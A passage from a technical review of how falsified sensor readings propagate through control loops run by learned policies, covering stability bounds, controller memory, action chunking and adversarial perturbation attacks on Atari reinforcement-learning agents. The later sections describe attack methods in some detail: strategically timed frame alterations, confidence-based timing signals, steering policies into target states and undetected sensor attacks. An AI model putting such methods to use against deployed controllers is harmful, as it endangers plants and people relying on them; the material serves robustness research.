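Stein calls the quantity under the integral "dirt" and compares the control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the designer can't spread it in a very thin layer over the infinite range of high frequencies, because the loop would have to behave precisely as designed at all those frequencies, and physical hardware doesn't. Beyond some "available bandwidth", an engineer can count on the response dying away but no more than that, so nearly all the dirt has to go below that limit.

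The tank without dead time is an exception, because its PC falls off only as 1/ω. For such loops, Chen, in *principles of feedback design*, gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = -\frac{k_s}{2},$$

where k_s is the limit of sPC for large s, here the policy slope divided by the time constant. At slope 5, the integral itself is about −0.08. S is below 1 at every finite frequency, so the feedback never makes a disturbance worse. Any dead time, however short, brings the integral back to zero.

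Bode's integral constrains S, while sensor errors act through T. Because T = 1 − S, |T| is at least |S| − 1. At slope 12 with 10 seconds of dead time, |S| peaks at about 4.2, so |T| must reach at least 3.2 there. At slope 5, |S| peaks at only 1.5, which doesn't force any amplification of sensor errors, and none occurs. The integral therefore forces some loops to amplify false readings, namely those where the designer requires strong suppression of slow disturbances and the hardware leaves only a narrow frequency range for the resulting increase in |S|.

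Mohtadi derives the equivalent constraints for sampled loops in *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems* and concludes that each loop has a sampling rate beyond which performance barely improves. At slope 12, even continuous updates would lower the tank's peak only from 4.1 to 3.4, because the 10-second pipe delay remains.

For unstable plants, the right-hand side is no longer zero. It becomes π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions, so the amplification outweighs the reduction. Stein applies this to balancing a stick by hand. A stick of length L with its weight at the tip falls away at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a person can respond usefully up to about 2 hertz. If the balancer spreads the dirt evenly over that range, S has the value

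$$e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}$$

throughout, where Ω_a is the available bandwidth in radians per second. This comes to 2.2 for a stick of 1 metre and 4.8 for one of 25 centimetres. Stein finds that it rises dramatically below about a foot and a half. For the short stick, T must then reach at least 3.8 at some frequency, so an error in where the balancer sees the stick can move it almost four times as far. A machine with the same bandwidth would face the same limit, whether an engineer designed its controller or a program learned it.

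### Growth before decay

Resonance needs an error that keeps returning at the right rhythm. In a plant with several variables, a single push can also produce a deviation that grows for a while before it fades, even though the loop is stable. Take a loop with two variables whose deviation changes at each step according to

$$e(k+1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} e(k).$$

Both eigenvalues (the matrix's decay factors) are 0.9. In a loop with one variable, a factor of 0.9 would shrink every deviation by a tenth per step. Here the first variable loses a tenth of its deviation at each step but also gains the second variable's whole deviation.

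Suppose a false reading has displaced only the second variable, by 1, so that the deviation starts at (0, 1). After k steps, the first variable's deviation is

$$k \times 0.9^{\,k-1}.$$

For an initial displacement of 1, the first variable's deviation is 1 after one step, 3.28 after five, and 3.87 after nine and ten. It then declines, but doesn't fall below 1 until step 35. If the initial displacement is 3 and the first variable has a margin of 10, the plant crosses its limit at step 6, when the reading may have long been correct again. An alarm that monitors only the first variable would not detect the displacement at the start.

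A deviation that starts at (1, 0), by contrast, only shrinks. The damage therefore depends on which variable the wrong command moves first, and the eigenvalues don't show this dependence.

*Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov, 2018) obtains the same formula for a single quantity whose next value depends on its last two. The peak is 3.87, as above, if those two values start at 0 and 1, and about 7.0 if they start at −1 and 1. The peak grows as the decay factor approaches 1 and as the number of past values involved increases, so it can be large even when decay is fast. For example, with four equal factors of 0.75, a start at (0, 0, 0, 1) leads to a peak of 16.5.

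The effect depends on how the variables are coupled, not on the equal factors used in the example. Wu (2026), in *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a family of simulated linear loops. All had the same eigenvalues, the largest being 0.93, and differed only in the directions of their eigenvectors, the patterns of deviation that decay without changing shape. The closer the eigenvectors were to parallel, the larger the temporary growth, with a correlation of 0.996 between the measure of this overlap and the peak growth.

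Wu then took a loop with a peak growth of 5.55 and smoothed the disturbances entering through the command. The variance of the applied command fell by 92%, but the total variance of the plant's variables fell by only 22%. In a simulated quadrotor drone, the corresponding reductions at the strongest disturbance were 88% and 37%. A steady command is therefore weak evidence that the plant is steady. Smoothing mostly removes fast changes, to which the plant probably responded little anyway. Wu disturbed the command rather than the sensor, but a false reading also reaches the plant through the command, so its effect grows in the same way.

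A general bound on this growth comes from the Kreiss constant, written 𝒦(A) for a matrix A. *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (2019) gives the theorem for sampled systems as

$$\mathcal{K}(A) \;\le\; \sup_{k\ge 0}\|A^k\| \;\le\; e\,n\,\mathcal{K}(A),$$

where n is the number of variables and the middle term is the largest factor by which any deviation can grow. For the two-variable example, the Kreiss constant is about 2.6, so the growth must lie between 2.6 and 14. The true figure is 3.9. The lower bound is the useful half here: it proves that some deviation will more than double, without a search through starting points.

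In a strictly linear loop, even a large temporary deviation eventually disappears, but a real plant may not be linear that far from its operating point. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) notes that temporary growth can trigger nonlinear effects that lead to instability or lasting oscillation, even when the eigenvalues suggest good damping. Polyak and colleagues similarly note that a large deviation can carry the plant out of the region from which it would have returned.

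### Memory in the controller

Dead time is a kind of memory in the plant. If a pipe has a ten-second delay, commands sent in the last ten seconds have not yet affected its output. Controllers can have memory too, and a false reading that enters it keeps affecting commands after the sensor recovers.

The simplest case is a filter that averages out noise. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of its old value each second and adds 10% of the new reading. One reading wrong by 10 becomes an error of 1, followed by 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and these errors still add up to 10. A slow tank responds mainly to the total, so the filter gives little protection from a single false reading, although it does suppress errors that alternate in sign.

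The filter also slows the controller. With a filter time constant of 10 seconds, the tank with 10 seconds of dead time becomes unstable at a slope of about 12.8 instead of 16.35, even if the policy updates continuously. The policy with slope 12 is then barely stable, and the peak of T rises from 3.4 to about 22. Adding this filter to block fast false readings would therefore make the loop far more vulnerable to slow ones.

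Integral action is a more common form of memory. The controller keeps a running total of the error and adds a multiple of that total to the command. A purely proportional policy with slope 5 leaves one-sixth of a lasting disturbance uncorrected. Integral action removes that remainder because the total keeps growing until the error is zero. For the same reason, a lasting sensor error moves the water by its full amount instead of five-sixths of it.

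The running total causes another problem, called integral windup, when the actuator reaches its limit. The actuator can't do any more, so the error persists and the total keeps growing even though it no longer affects the command.

In an example with the small tank and no dead time, the controller has a slope of 5, its integral action changes the command by 0.5 per second for each degree of error, and the command can move 60 units either way from neutral. The water starts at its setpoint, and the thermometer then reads 20 degrees too low for 15 seconds. The heater stays at its limit throughout, so the water is 8.4 degrees too warm when the thermometer recovers. By then the running total amounts to 120 units of command. With the correct reading, the slope alone would put the command 42 units below neutral, but the running total keeps the heater at full power for another three seconds. The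 command doesn't drop below neutral until 12 seconds after the thermometer recovers.

| Controller | Highest deviation | Time after the false reading began |
|---|---|---|
| proportional only | 8.4 degrees | 15 s |
| with integral action | 11.6 degrees | 25 s |
| with integral action, frozen while the heater is at its limit | 8.4 degrees | 15 s |

With a margin of 10 degrees, the water crosses the limit only under the second controller, four seconds after the false reading ends. It later falls almost 3 degrees below the setpoint before it settles.

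The water cannot just return to the setpoint, because the running total must be back at its original value once the loop has settled. All the readings since the start, measured from the setpoint, must therefore sum to zero. The thermometer's error contributed −300 degree-seconds (20 degrees for 15 seconds), so the true deviation must contribute +300. With the proportional controller, it contributes only 200. Freezing the total when the heater reaches its limit avoids most of this, but a smaller false reading that never drives the heater that far will still accumulate in full.

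Integral action can also hinder an attacker. Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, used a physical test system to try attacks designed to avoid detection. When the controller's own dynamics were stable, the attack worked and did nearly as much damage as theory predicted. Integral action slowed the attacker down, and an attacker who didn't know the controller's internal state exactly could not stay hidden. This is plausible because a small error in the attacker's estimate of an integrator's state doesn't fade the way it would in a controller with stable dynamics.

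A false reading can also persist in a state estimator, which calculates quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as speed from successive positions. If the reading from a position sensor sampled every 0.1 seconds jumps by 1 centimetre, the apparent speed is 10 centimetres per second. An estimator that incorporates even part of this jump holds a wrong speed until later readings correct it, and the controller may brake a machine that is standing still.

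How a controller stores its information can matter under attack even when it makes no difference in normal operation. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes controllers that behave identically on true readings but differ in how far a hidden sensor attack can push the plant, and demonstrates this on a process with four connected water tanks. As a simple illustration, a controller could take a tank's level either from a level sensor or from a running sum of the measured flows. With accurate sensors and a correct starting level, both methods give the same commands, so tests of normal performance would not distinguish them. If someone falsifies the level sensor, only the first method passes the error on.

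Learned policies can have any of these kinds of memory. Some take the last few readings as inputs, so a false reading drops out after a fixed number of steps. Recurrent policies carry an internal state from each step to the next, and training determines how long information stays in it. If a network keeps 99% of a stored value at each step, an error in that value takes 69 steps to halve, unless later readings overwrite it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *ARB4WM* that early or frequent falsification was especially harmful to agents with such a state. With any of these controllers, the memory can still be wrong after the plant has returned to its setpoint, and the next command may move the plant away again.

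## Stability theorems: when a nonlinear learned loop forgets an error

The exact formulas for the deviation hold only while the loop is linear. With most neural policies, the factor that multiplies the deviation changes as the plant moves. Stability theorems instead give an upper limit on the deviation. They need only a few constants, but these must hold for the whole learned loop, and for neural policies they are often hard to find or don't exist.

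### Settling is not the same as forgetting

The standard property is input-to-state stability, or ISS. A loop has this property if its distance from the setpoint always satisfies

$$|x_t| \le \beta(|x_0|,\,t) + \alpha\big(\max_k |w_k|\big),$$

where w is any outside disturbance. The function β increases with the starting distance and fades to zero over time. The function α is zero without a disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) proves this inequality for a neural control loop that receives updates while it runs.

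A false reading counts as a disturbance, so an ISS loop ends up close to its setpoint if the false reading is small. During a transient, though, the inequality hardly restricts how far the false reading can move the plant from the path it would otherwise have taken. If the plant starts 40 degrees from its setpoint, β may allow it to be anywhere within 40 degrees of the setpoint for a while, so two permitted paths could be 80 degrees apart.

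*A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in the plane. Each step reduces the state's distance from the origin by a fixed percentage and turns the state by a fixed angle, counterclockwise in the right half of the plane and clockwise in the left half. Every path converges to the origin, and the system is ISS. For illustration, suppose the distance shrinks by 2% and the angle is 0.2 radians per step. Two paths start 10 units below the origin and 0.01 apart, one on the dividing line and one just to its left. They go round the origin in opposite directions and are 17 units apart after seven steps. They come together again on the far side after about 16 steps.

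Incremental input-to-state stability rules this out by comparing two paths with each other instead of with the setpoint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use an exponential version. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two paths x and x′ satisfy

$$\|x'_{t+1}-x_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x'_1-x_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|w'_k-w_k\|,$$

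where w is now anything added to the policy's commands. The rotating example would need a C of at least 1,700 for a starting gap of 0.01, and a smaller gap would need a larger C, so no constant works. Pfrommer and colleagues also define a "nominal" version that compares only a disturbed path with an undisturbed one. That is all the analysis of a false reading requires.

### The bound for a false reading

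Suppose the plant runs twice from the same state, once with true readings (path x) and once with false ones (path x′). In the second run, the command at step k splits into two parts:

$$\pi(x'_k+d_k) = \pi(x'_k) + w_k, \qquad w_k = \pi(x'_k+d_k)-\pi(x'_k).$$

The first part is the policy's response to the true state, which is already in the undisturbed loop, so the falsified reading adds only w. If the policy's slope is at most L and no reading is wrong by more than ε, the size of w is at most Lε.

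Both runs start from the same state, so the first term of the incremental inequality is zero. A single false reading leaves only one term in the sum. Counting t from the moment the plant first responds, the deviation e satisfies

$$\|e_t\| \le C L\,\varepsilon\,\rho^{t}.$$

If every reading is false, the terms add up to at most

$$C L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\cdots) = \frac{C L\,\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

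The derivation relies on these assumptions:

- The plant together with this particular policy satisfies the incremental inequality, with the same C and ρ wherever either path goes. Stability of the plant alone, or of the plant with another controller, is not enough.
- The policy slope is at most L everywhere between the true reading and the false one.
- The command depends only on the current reading. If the controller has memory, its stored values must count as part of the state, and the bound needs an extra term for the error that enters them directly. Commands still travelling through a pipe must also count as part of the state.
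- The falsification changes nothing except the readings. Both runs have the same physics, setpoints and outside disturbances, and any random choices come out the same way.

These constants also help with the earlier bound from Liu and colleagues, which assumed that everything after the false reading goes as badly as possible. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the cost of each step changes by at most one unit per unit change in state or command, a single command that is off by w changes the total later cost by at most C(2 + L)|w|/(1 − ρ). In a loop that forgets quickly, this change stays small however long the run lasts.

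### How tight the bound is

For the small tank with a policy slope of magnitude 5, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9403 are valid constants. When readings are wrong by 10 degrees, the bound is 50 degrees for one false reading and 838 degrees for a lasting error, while the true values are 0.50 and 8.33 degrees.

The bound is a hundred times too large because the definition gives a unit of command the same weight as a unit of state, but one unit of command moves this tank by only 0.00995 degrees in a second. If we measure the command in units that each move the tank by 1 degree in a second, the slope becomes 0.04975 and both bounds are exact. Whether a policy slope of 5 is large therefore depends on how far one unit of command moves the plant in one step.

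*Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Boffi, Tu and Slotine, 2020) avoids the problem by adding the disturbance directly to the state and giving it its own constant. The paper also describes contraction, a way to check incremental stability. A loop is contracting if small gaps between paths shrink by at least a fixed factor per step at every state, under a suitable distance measure whose scale may vary from state to state. A large gap is a chain of small ones, so it shrinks too. C is then the ratio between the largest and smallest scale of the distance measure.

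In a loop with one variable, the ordinary distance between two states is often enough to show that the loop forgets an error. Suppose the tank's policy has a slope of −5 near the setpoint and is flat further away. Each step then multiplies a small deviation by a factor between 0.9403 and 0.99005, which is always below 1, so C = 1 and ρ = 0.99005 are valid for the whole range. But these constants describe the flat region, where only the tank's physics removes the deviation. Using them raises the guaranteed halving time from 11 to 69 seconds, and raises the bound on the deviation caused by a lasting sensor error of 10 degrees from 8.3 to 50 degrees, even if the water never leaves the region where the policy corrects it.

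When the loop has several variables, C must also cover temporary growth. In the two-variable loop from the previous section, a deviation of 1 grew to 3.87 although both eigenvalues were 0.9. For this loop, the smallest C that works is about 7.6 with ρ = 0.95 and about 37 with ρ = 0.91. With ρ = 0.9, no C is large enough. A decay rate without its C is therefore of little use for judging whether the plant will cross a limit.

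### Where neural policies break the assumptions

For large networks, engineers have to estimate L, and a loose estimate makes the bound equally loose. Some methods avoid L by analysing the loop as a whole. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives conditions that guarantee that paths converge and that the incremental gain is finite. A finite incremental gain limits the total squared difference between two outputs relative to that between two inputs. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails them may still be stable. An incremental gain of G also limits the peak deviation only weakly when the falsification is long. One reading wrong by ε can move the output by at most Gε, but for N such readings the limit is Gε√N, which keeps rising with N even if the actual deviation has levelled off.

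Another approach is to train a second network as a certificate, a function that measures the gap between two paths and whose value must shrink from step to step, apart from an allowance for different inputs. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) does this for plants whose equations are unknown. If the training converges under the paper's conditions, the system is incrementally stable for bounded inputs, but a failure to converge doesn't show whether the system is stable.

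Some policies have no finite L because their commands jump. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, consider a robot that learns from demonstrations in which the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They point out that such branching is incompatible with the stability notions that earlier work took from classical control theory. They use low-level controllers to keep the robot close to whichever path it has chosen. A small false reading at the branching point could presumably still switch the robot to the other side. The deviation would then stay large until the routes met, but the robot might be safe on either route.

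Often the constants hold only in part of the state space. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) presents a controller that keeps the plant inside a chosen safe set and makes paths within it converge. If the design uses a learned model of the plant, both guarantees hold only with a stated minimum probability. A regional guarantee helps against a false reading only if the disturbed path also stays in the region. An engineer would have to check that the largest deviation the bound allows is smaller than the distance from the undisturbed path to the region's edge.

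Saturation is one reason for such regional limits. An integrating plant keeps its whole deviation until one of the two paths leaves saturation. This takes longer the further away the paths start, so no single C works for every starting point. An unstable plant may never return, as in the earlier example with a command limit of 8.

Total reward doesn't reliably show whether a loop forgets an error. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, for a policy with limited slope, incremental stability is equivalent to a continuity condition on total future reward. A small change in the state or command must have a correspondingly limited effect on that total, and this must hold for every reward in a sufficiently varied family. Their example shows why one reward is not enough. The state changes sign at every step, so a deviation never fades. But if the reward is the state's value, it adds up to zero over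 an even number of steps from any starting point, so the deviation doesn't affect the total.

### A stable plant, a stable expert and an unstable copy

A policy that closely copies an expert controller can make the loop unstable, even if the plant is stable both by itself and with the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for imitation learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert's commands and can't try anything out on the plant.

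There is a family of smooth control problems in which the plant satisfies the exponential incremental inequality both alone and under the expert's control. A learner can match the expert's recorded commands with an error that shrinks as recordings accumulate. But suppose a learning method produces only smooth, memoryless policies, whose random noise, if any, doesn't depend on the state. Then, on at least one problem in the family, the loss in operation grows in proportion to 1.05^H times the achievable error on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H, and no policy learned only from the expert's recordings avoids it in the worst case, even if it uses memory or randomness.

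The proof starts from two plants with two variables each. For one choice of its parameter, they are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.3\\-0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.95&0.3\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each step multiplies the state by the matrix and adds the command. Both plants are stable without commands. Each has its own expert, which removes any deviation in the first variable in one step. The recordings from this part of the state space show that both experts cancel the 0.3 in the top right corner, but not how either expert responds to the first variable, because that variable is always zero there.

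A policy that copies this cancellation removes the coupling that kept the first plant stable. Applying no control would have been stable but would not have matched the expert. If the policy responds to the first variable with slope q, each step multiplies a deviation in that variable by 1.2 + q in the first plant and by −0.95 + q in the second. No q gives both factors a magnitude below 1. The best compromise, q = −0.125, gives both a magnitude of 1.075, so an error of 0.001 grows to 1.4 in 100 steps. If the learner guesses the wrong expert, the magnitude is 2.15, and the same error exceeds 1 by the tenth step.

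These theorems address learning error and do not model an attacker. The initial error of 0.001 comes from a part of the expert's behaviour that the policy has learned imperfectly. Its later growth depends only on the plant and the policy, so a single false reading that displaced the first variable by 0.001 would start the same growth.

The exponential lower bounds don't carry over in the same way. They describe the hardest problem in a family, which may be far from typical. They also cover only policies learned from recordings, including those trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. If a simulator resembled the plant, a policy trained in it by trial and error would encounter deviations in the first variable and lose reward for letting them grow. The theorems don't contradict the bound with C, ρ and L, because that bound requires the learned loop itself to be stable.

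In Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments on this type of problem, the learned policies performed worse in operation as training went on, while their error on held-out data fell. An engineer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought the policies were improving. Over long runs, even random commands did better than the learned policies, because the plant damped the effects of those commands.

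More varied recordings can help. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the plant, but record the commands without the noise. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. They prove that if the plant is smooth and stable under the expert, and half of the recordings are made this way, the total squared error in operation is at most the squared error on the recordings times a factor proportional to the number of steps. Such training probably also helps after a false reading, because the policy then has to recover from the same kind of displacement.

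### Committing to several commands at once

Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which the policy reads the sensors, commits to a sequence of commands (a chunk), and reads the sensors again only after the plant has carried out the whole sequence. They prove that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable by itself, even though the policy reads the sensors less often.

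A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose the plant alone satisfies the incremental inequality with constants C and ρ. The policy plans each chunk of ℓ commands using an internal model, and in that model the loop is stable with the same constants. If two paths are a distance e apart when the policy reads the sensors, their k-th planned commands differ by at most LCρ^(k−1)e. Putting these differences into the plant's inequality limits the gap at the end of the chunk to

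$$\left(C\rho^{\ell} + \ell\,C^2L\,\rho^{\ell-1}\right)e.$$

With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 5, the factor in brackets is 5.9 for a single command and drops below 1 at 55 commands. From that length on, the plant removes more error during a chunk than the policy adds at its start. The internal model doesn't have to match the real plant. According to the full theorem, the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the slope and stability constants. With chunks of that length, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the learning error, however long the run.

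The theorem doesn't apply to plants that are unstable by themselves. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. They attribute this to the arm's low-level position controllers, which stabilize the system that the policy controls. They call the effect of chunking "disastrous" for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such controllers.

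Even robot arms may not meet the theorems' stability requirement. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one command at many states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and fitted the rate at which the resulting deviation grew or shrank. This rate is a short-term analogue of the Lyapunov exponent, which other researchers have measured on trained agents. With the remaining commands fixed, the deviation clearly shrank over 24 steps at no more than 5.5% of states in any dataset and clearly grew at 3 to 31%. At the other states, it changed less than twofold or the direction was uncertain. Over the first eight steps, it grew at 40 to 85% of states, so errors typically grew fast and then levelled off. When the policy chose a new command at every step, growth was often no longer clear, but clear decay was still rare.

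A single false reading also produces a single wrong command, so this is fairly direct evidence about how such policies recover. The steady halving in the tank example seems to be a poor model for them. But these policies learned by imitation, mostly without practice in recovering, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning might do better.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that committing to a sequence of actions is what makes chunking help. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new command at every step but base it on an old reading. Across 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 69% for ordinary policies, 89% with chunking and 94% with a delay. They attribute this partly to older readings containing less accumulated error. On the tool-hanging task, chunking beat a fixed delay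 by 75% to 52%, but a delay chosen at random at each step reached 72%. A fixed delay would presumably give no protection from a false reading, because the policy would still act on it later.

None of these studies tested chunking with falsified sensors, so the following is an inference from the linear examples. Suppose the policy uses an accurate model of the plant to plan a chunk from a single reading that is 10 degrees too low. The planned commands start at 50 and taper off because the model predicts the plant will warm. The table shows the largest deviation before the policy reads the sensor again.

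| Chunk length | Self-regulating | Integrating | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 60 seconds | 5.9 | 9.5 | 17.4 |

A chunk chosen on a false reading therefore does more harm than a single wrong command. But a policy with 10-second chunks ignores nine out of ten readings, so one false reading at a random time usually has no effect. The average accumulated deviation in the self-regulating tank is almost the same with chunking (8.0 degree-seconds) as without it (8.3). The deviation is also similar if all readings are 10 degrees too low for 10 seconds (3.6 degrees with chunking and 3.8 without).

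Chunking does the most harm when the false reading arrives during planning, whether by chance or because an attacker knows the schedule. In the self-regulating tank, the deviation starts to fade after about 35 seconds, even if the chunk continues. In the unstable plant, it keeps growing. With a 60-second chunk, that one reading pushes the unstable plant past a margin of 10 after 28 seconds, more than half a minute before the next sensor reading is used.

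## Experiments in games: perturbations chosen step by step

Some of the first experiments with false readings in deep reinforcement learning used Atari video games. In these studies, the plant is the game program, the sensor reading is the picture on the screen, and the command is a joystick move. The experimenters altered the picture before it reached the policy but did not change the game itself.

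### From every frame to a few

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered every frame. They trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three methods. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future score for each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C and TRPO train a network that gives each action a probability. Every policy received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

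Huang and colleagues calculated for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the average score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered image in that format would remove the change completely. The researchers mention this to show that nobody would see the change. It also means that an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer, because the change would not survive an 8-bit camera.

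Such small changes work partly because they are made to so many inputs at once. If a network is roughly linear near a picture, shifting every input by ε in its worst direction changes the output by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the output with respect to each input. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers. If each had a slope of 0.1, an ε of 0.001 would move the output by about 2.8. With the same slopes and ε, the output of a policy that reads ten sensors would move by only 0.001. The extreme sensitivity of game policies is therefore weak evidence that a plant controller with ten thermometers and flow meters is similarly sensitive.

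Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, where the policy moves a paddle to return a ball, their calculation produced a fake ball below the real one. This is closer to a false reading in a plant, since one physical quantity is clearly wrong. Pictures altered to fool one policy also lowered the scores of separately trained policies, though usually by less.

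Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested whether an attacker must calculate a new alteration for every frame, using an A3C policy for Pong and an ε of 0.001. Altering only every tenth frame was not very effective. But when they calculated an alteration every tenth frame and kept applying it to the frames in between, the attack did as much damage as one recalculated for every frame. This fits the linear theory, in which a lasting error moves the plant much further than an isolated one. When only every tenth frame is altered, the nine unaltered frames that follow presumably give the policy time to move the paddle back.

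In a third version, Kos and Song altered frames only when the policy's estimate of its future score exceeded a threshold, which in Pong tends to happen when the policy is about to win a point. This version altered about 120 frames per game, against 125 for the version that altered every tenth frame, but it did much more damage because of when the false readings arrived.

An attack can succeed by altering very few frames. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) tested four policies on six Atari games and found that altering 1% of frames completely deceived a DQN policy in Breakout.

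### Lin's timing signal

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) set out the timing problem in general form. An attacker who can falsify only a limited number of steps must choose which steps to falsify, and how, to make the total score as low as possible. Solving this exactly is impractical because there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to choose when to attack in a run of only 100 steps, and each falsified image changes what happens afterwards.

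They used a shortcut instead. At each step they calculated the gap between the probabilities of the policy's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a\,|\,s) - \min_a \pi(a\,|\,s).$$

They altered the picture only if this gap reached a threshold, and chose the alteration to make the policy take the action it favored least. They reasoned that a well-trained policy strongly favors some actions over others when the choice matters. In their Pong example, the ball is far from the paddle at step 25, so the policy favors neither direction strongly and a false picture does no harm. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive, and a false picture makes the policy move the paddle down instead of up and miss the ball.

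In tests of DQN and A3C policies on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much, on average, as attacking all of them.

The signal's reliability depends on how well the policy's preferences match the harm a mistake would do. For DQN policies, Lin and colleagues convert the estimated future scores into probabilities. For two actions whose estimates differ by Δ, the gap between the probabilities is c = tanh(Δ/2), so a difference of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.05. If the game awarded ten times as many points, the same situation would give a gap of 0.46. A threshold that works under one scoring system may therefore fail under another. For A3C policies, the problem is instead that training can make them almost certain about an action that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

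Lin and colleagues also tried to steer policies into a chosen state. They trained a model to predict future screens from a sequence of actions, and searched for a sequence that would lead to the target. They altered the picture so that the policy would take the first action, then planned again from the new screen. For targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the predictions less accurate.

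Each target was a state that random actions had already reached from the starting point. A plant's dangerous states may be harder to reach, particularly if the actuator is weak. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can use a model of the plant to coordinate many small falsifications towards one goal, which the timing signal doesn't do.

### What the game design assumes

These experiments share four assumptions that matter for plants:

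- The budget applies to each step. Lin and colleagues also limit the number of false pictures, but neither limit takes account of their order or sign, although alternating errors largely cancel in a slow plant.
- The actions are discrete and can flip. Kos and Song's Pong policy has six actions but only three different effects: up, down and nothing. A slight change in the picture can turn "up" into "down", whereas a policy that sets a valve position with a moderate slope would move the valve slightly.
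- Time is counted in game steps. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second. A plan of 40 steps then covers less than three seconds. The step count alone doesn't tell an engineer how far a plant would move.
- The score measures the harm. A policy that loses a point in Pong gets a new ball, and the position that led to the loss no longer matters. A plant that crosses its safety limit doesn't get a fresh start like this.

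The second assumption also fits the bang-bang policies described earlier, which may be as sensitive as a game policy near their switching point.

### The attacker's task as a sequential problem

Formal models of these attacks take the plant's dynamics into account. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat the attacker as a second decision-maker. At each step the attacker sees the true state and picks a false reading within the budget, the policy responds, and the plant moves. To the attacker, the policy and the plant form a single system, which it can learn to control by ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo and Proutiere describe the earlier gradient methods as first-order approximations of an optimal attack, because those methods use the policy's behaviour on true readings and don't optimise over whole trajectories.

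The state-adversarial model that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 leads to the same view. If the policy and the plant are both deterministic, their equation for the worst case becomes

$$V(s) = \min_{|d|\le\varepsilon}\Big[\,r\big(s,\pi(s+d)\big) + \gamma\,V\big(f(s,\pi(s+d))\big)\Big].$$

Here r is the reward for one step, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that the policy still collects from state s if the attacker does the worst possible thing at every step. The V on the right also assumes continued attack, so it includes the later damage from a false reading that does no harm now but makes the next one more damaging.

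Many practical methods replace that V with the policy's ordinary value, which assumes that every later reading is true, so they evaluate each false reading as if it were the last. Kos and Song's threshold and Lin's signal for DQN policies work this way. A DQN's estimates include the expected later consequences of an action under the policy, but these methods leave out the attacker's own later steps.

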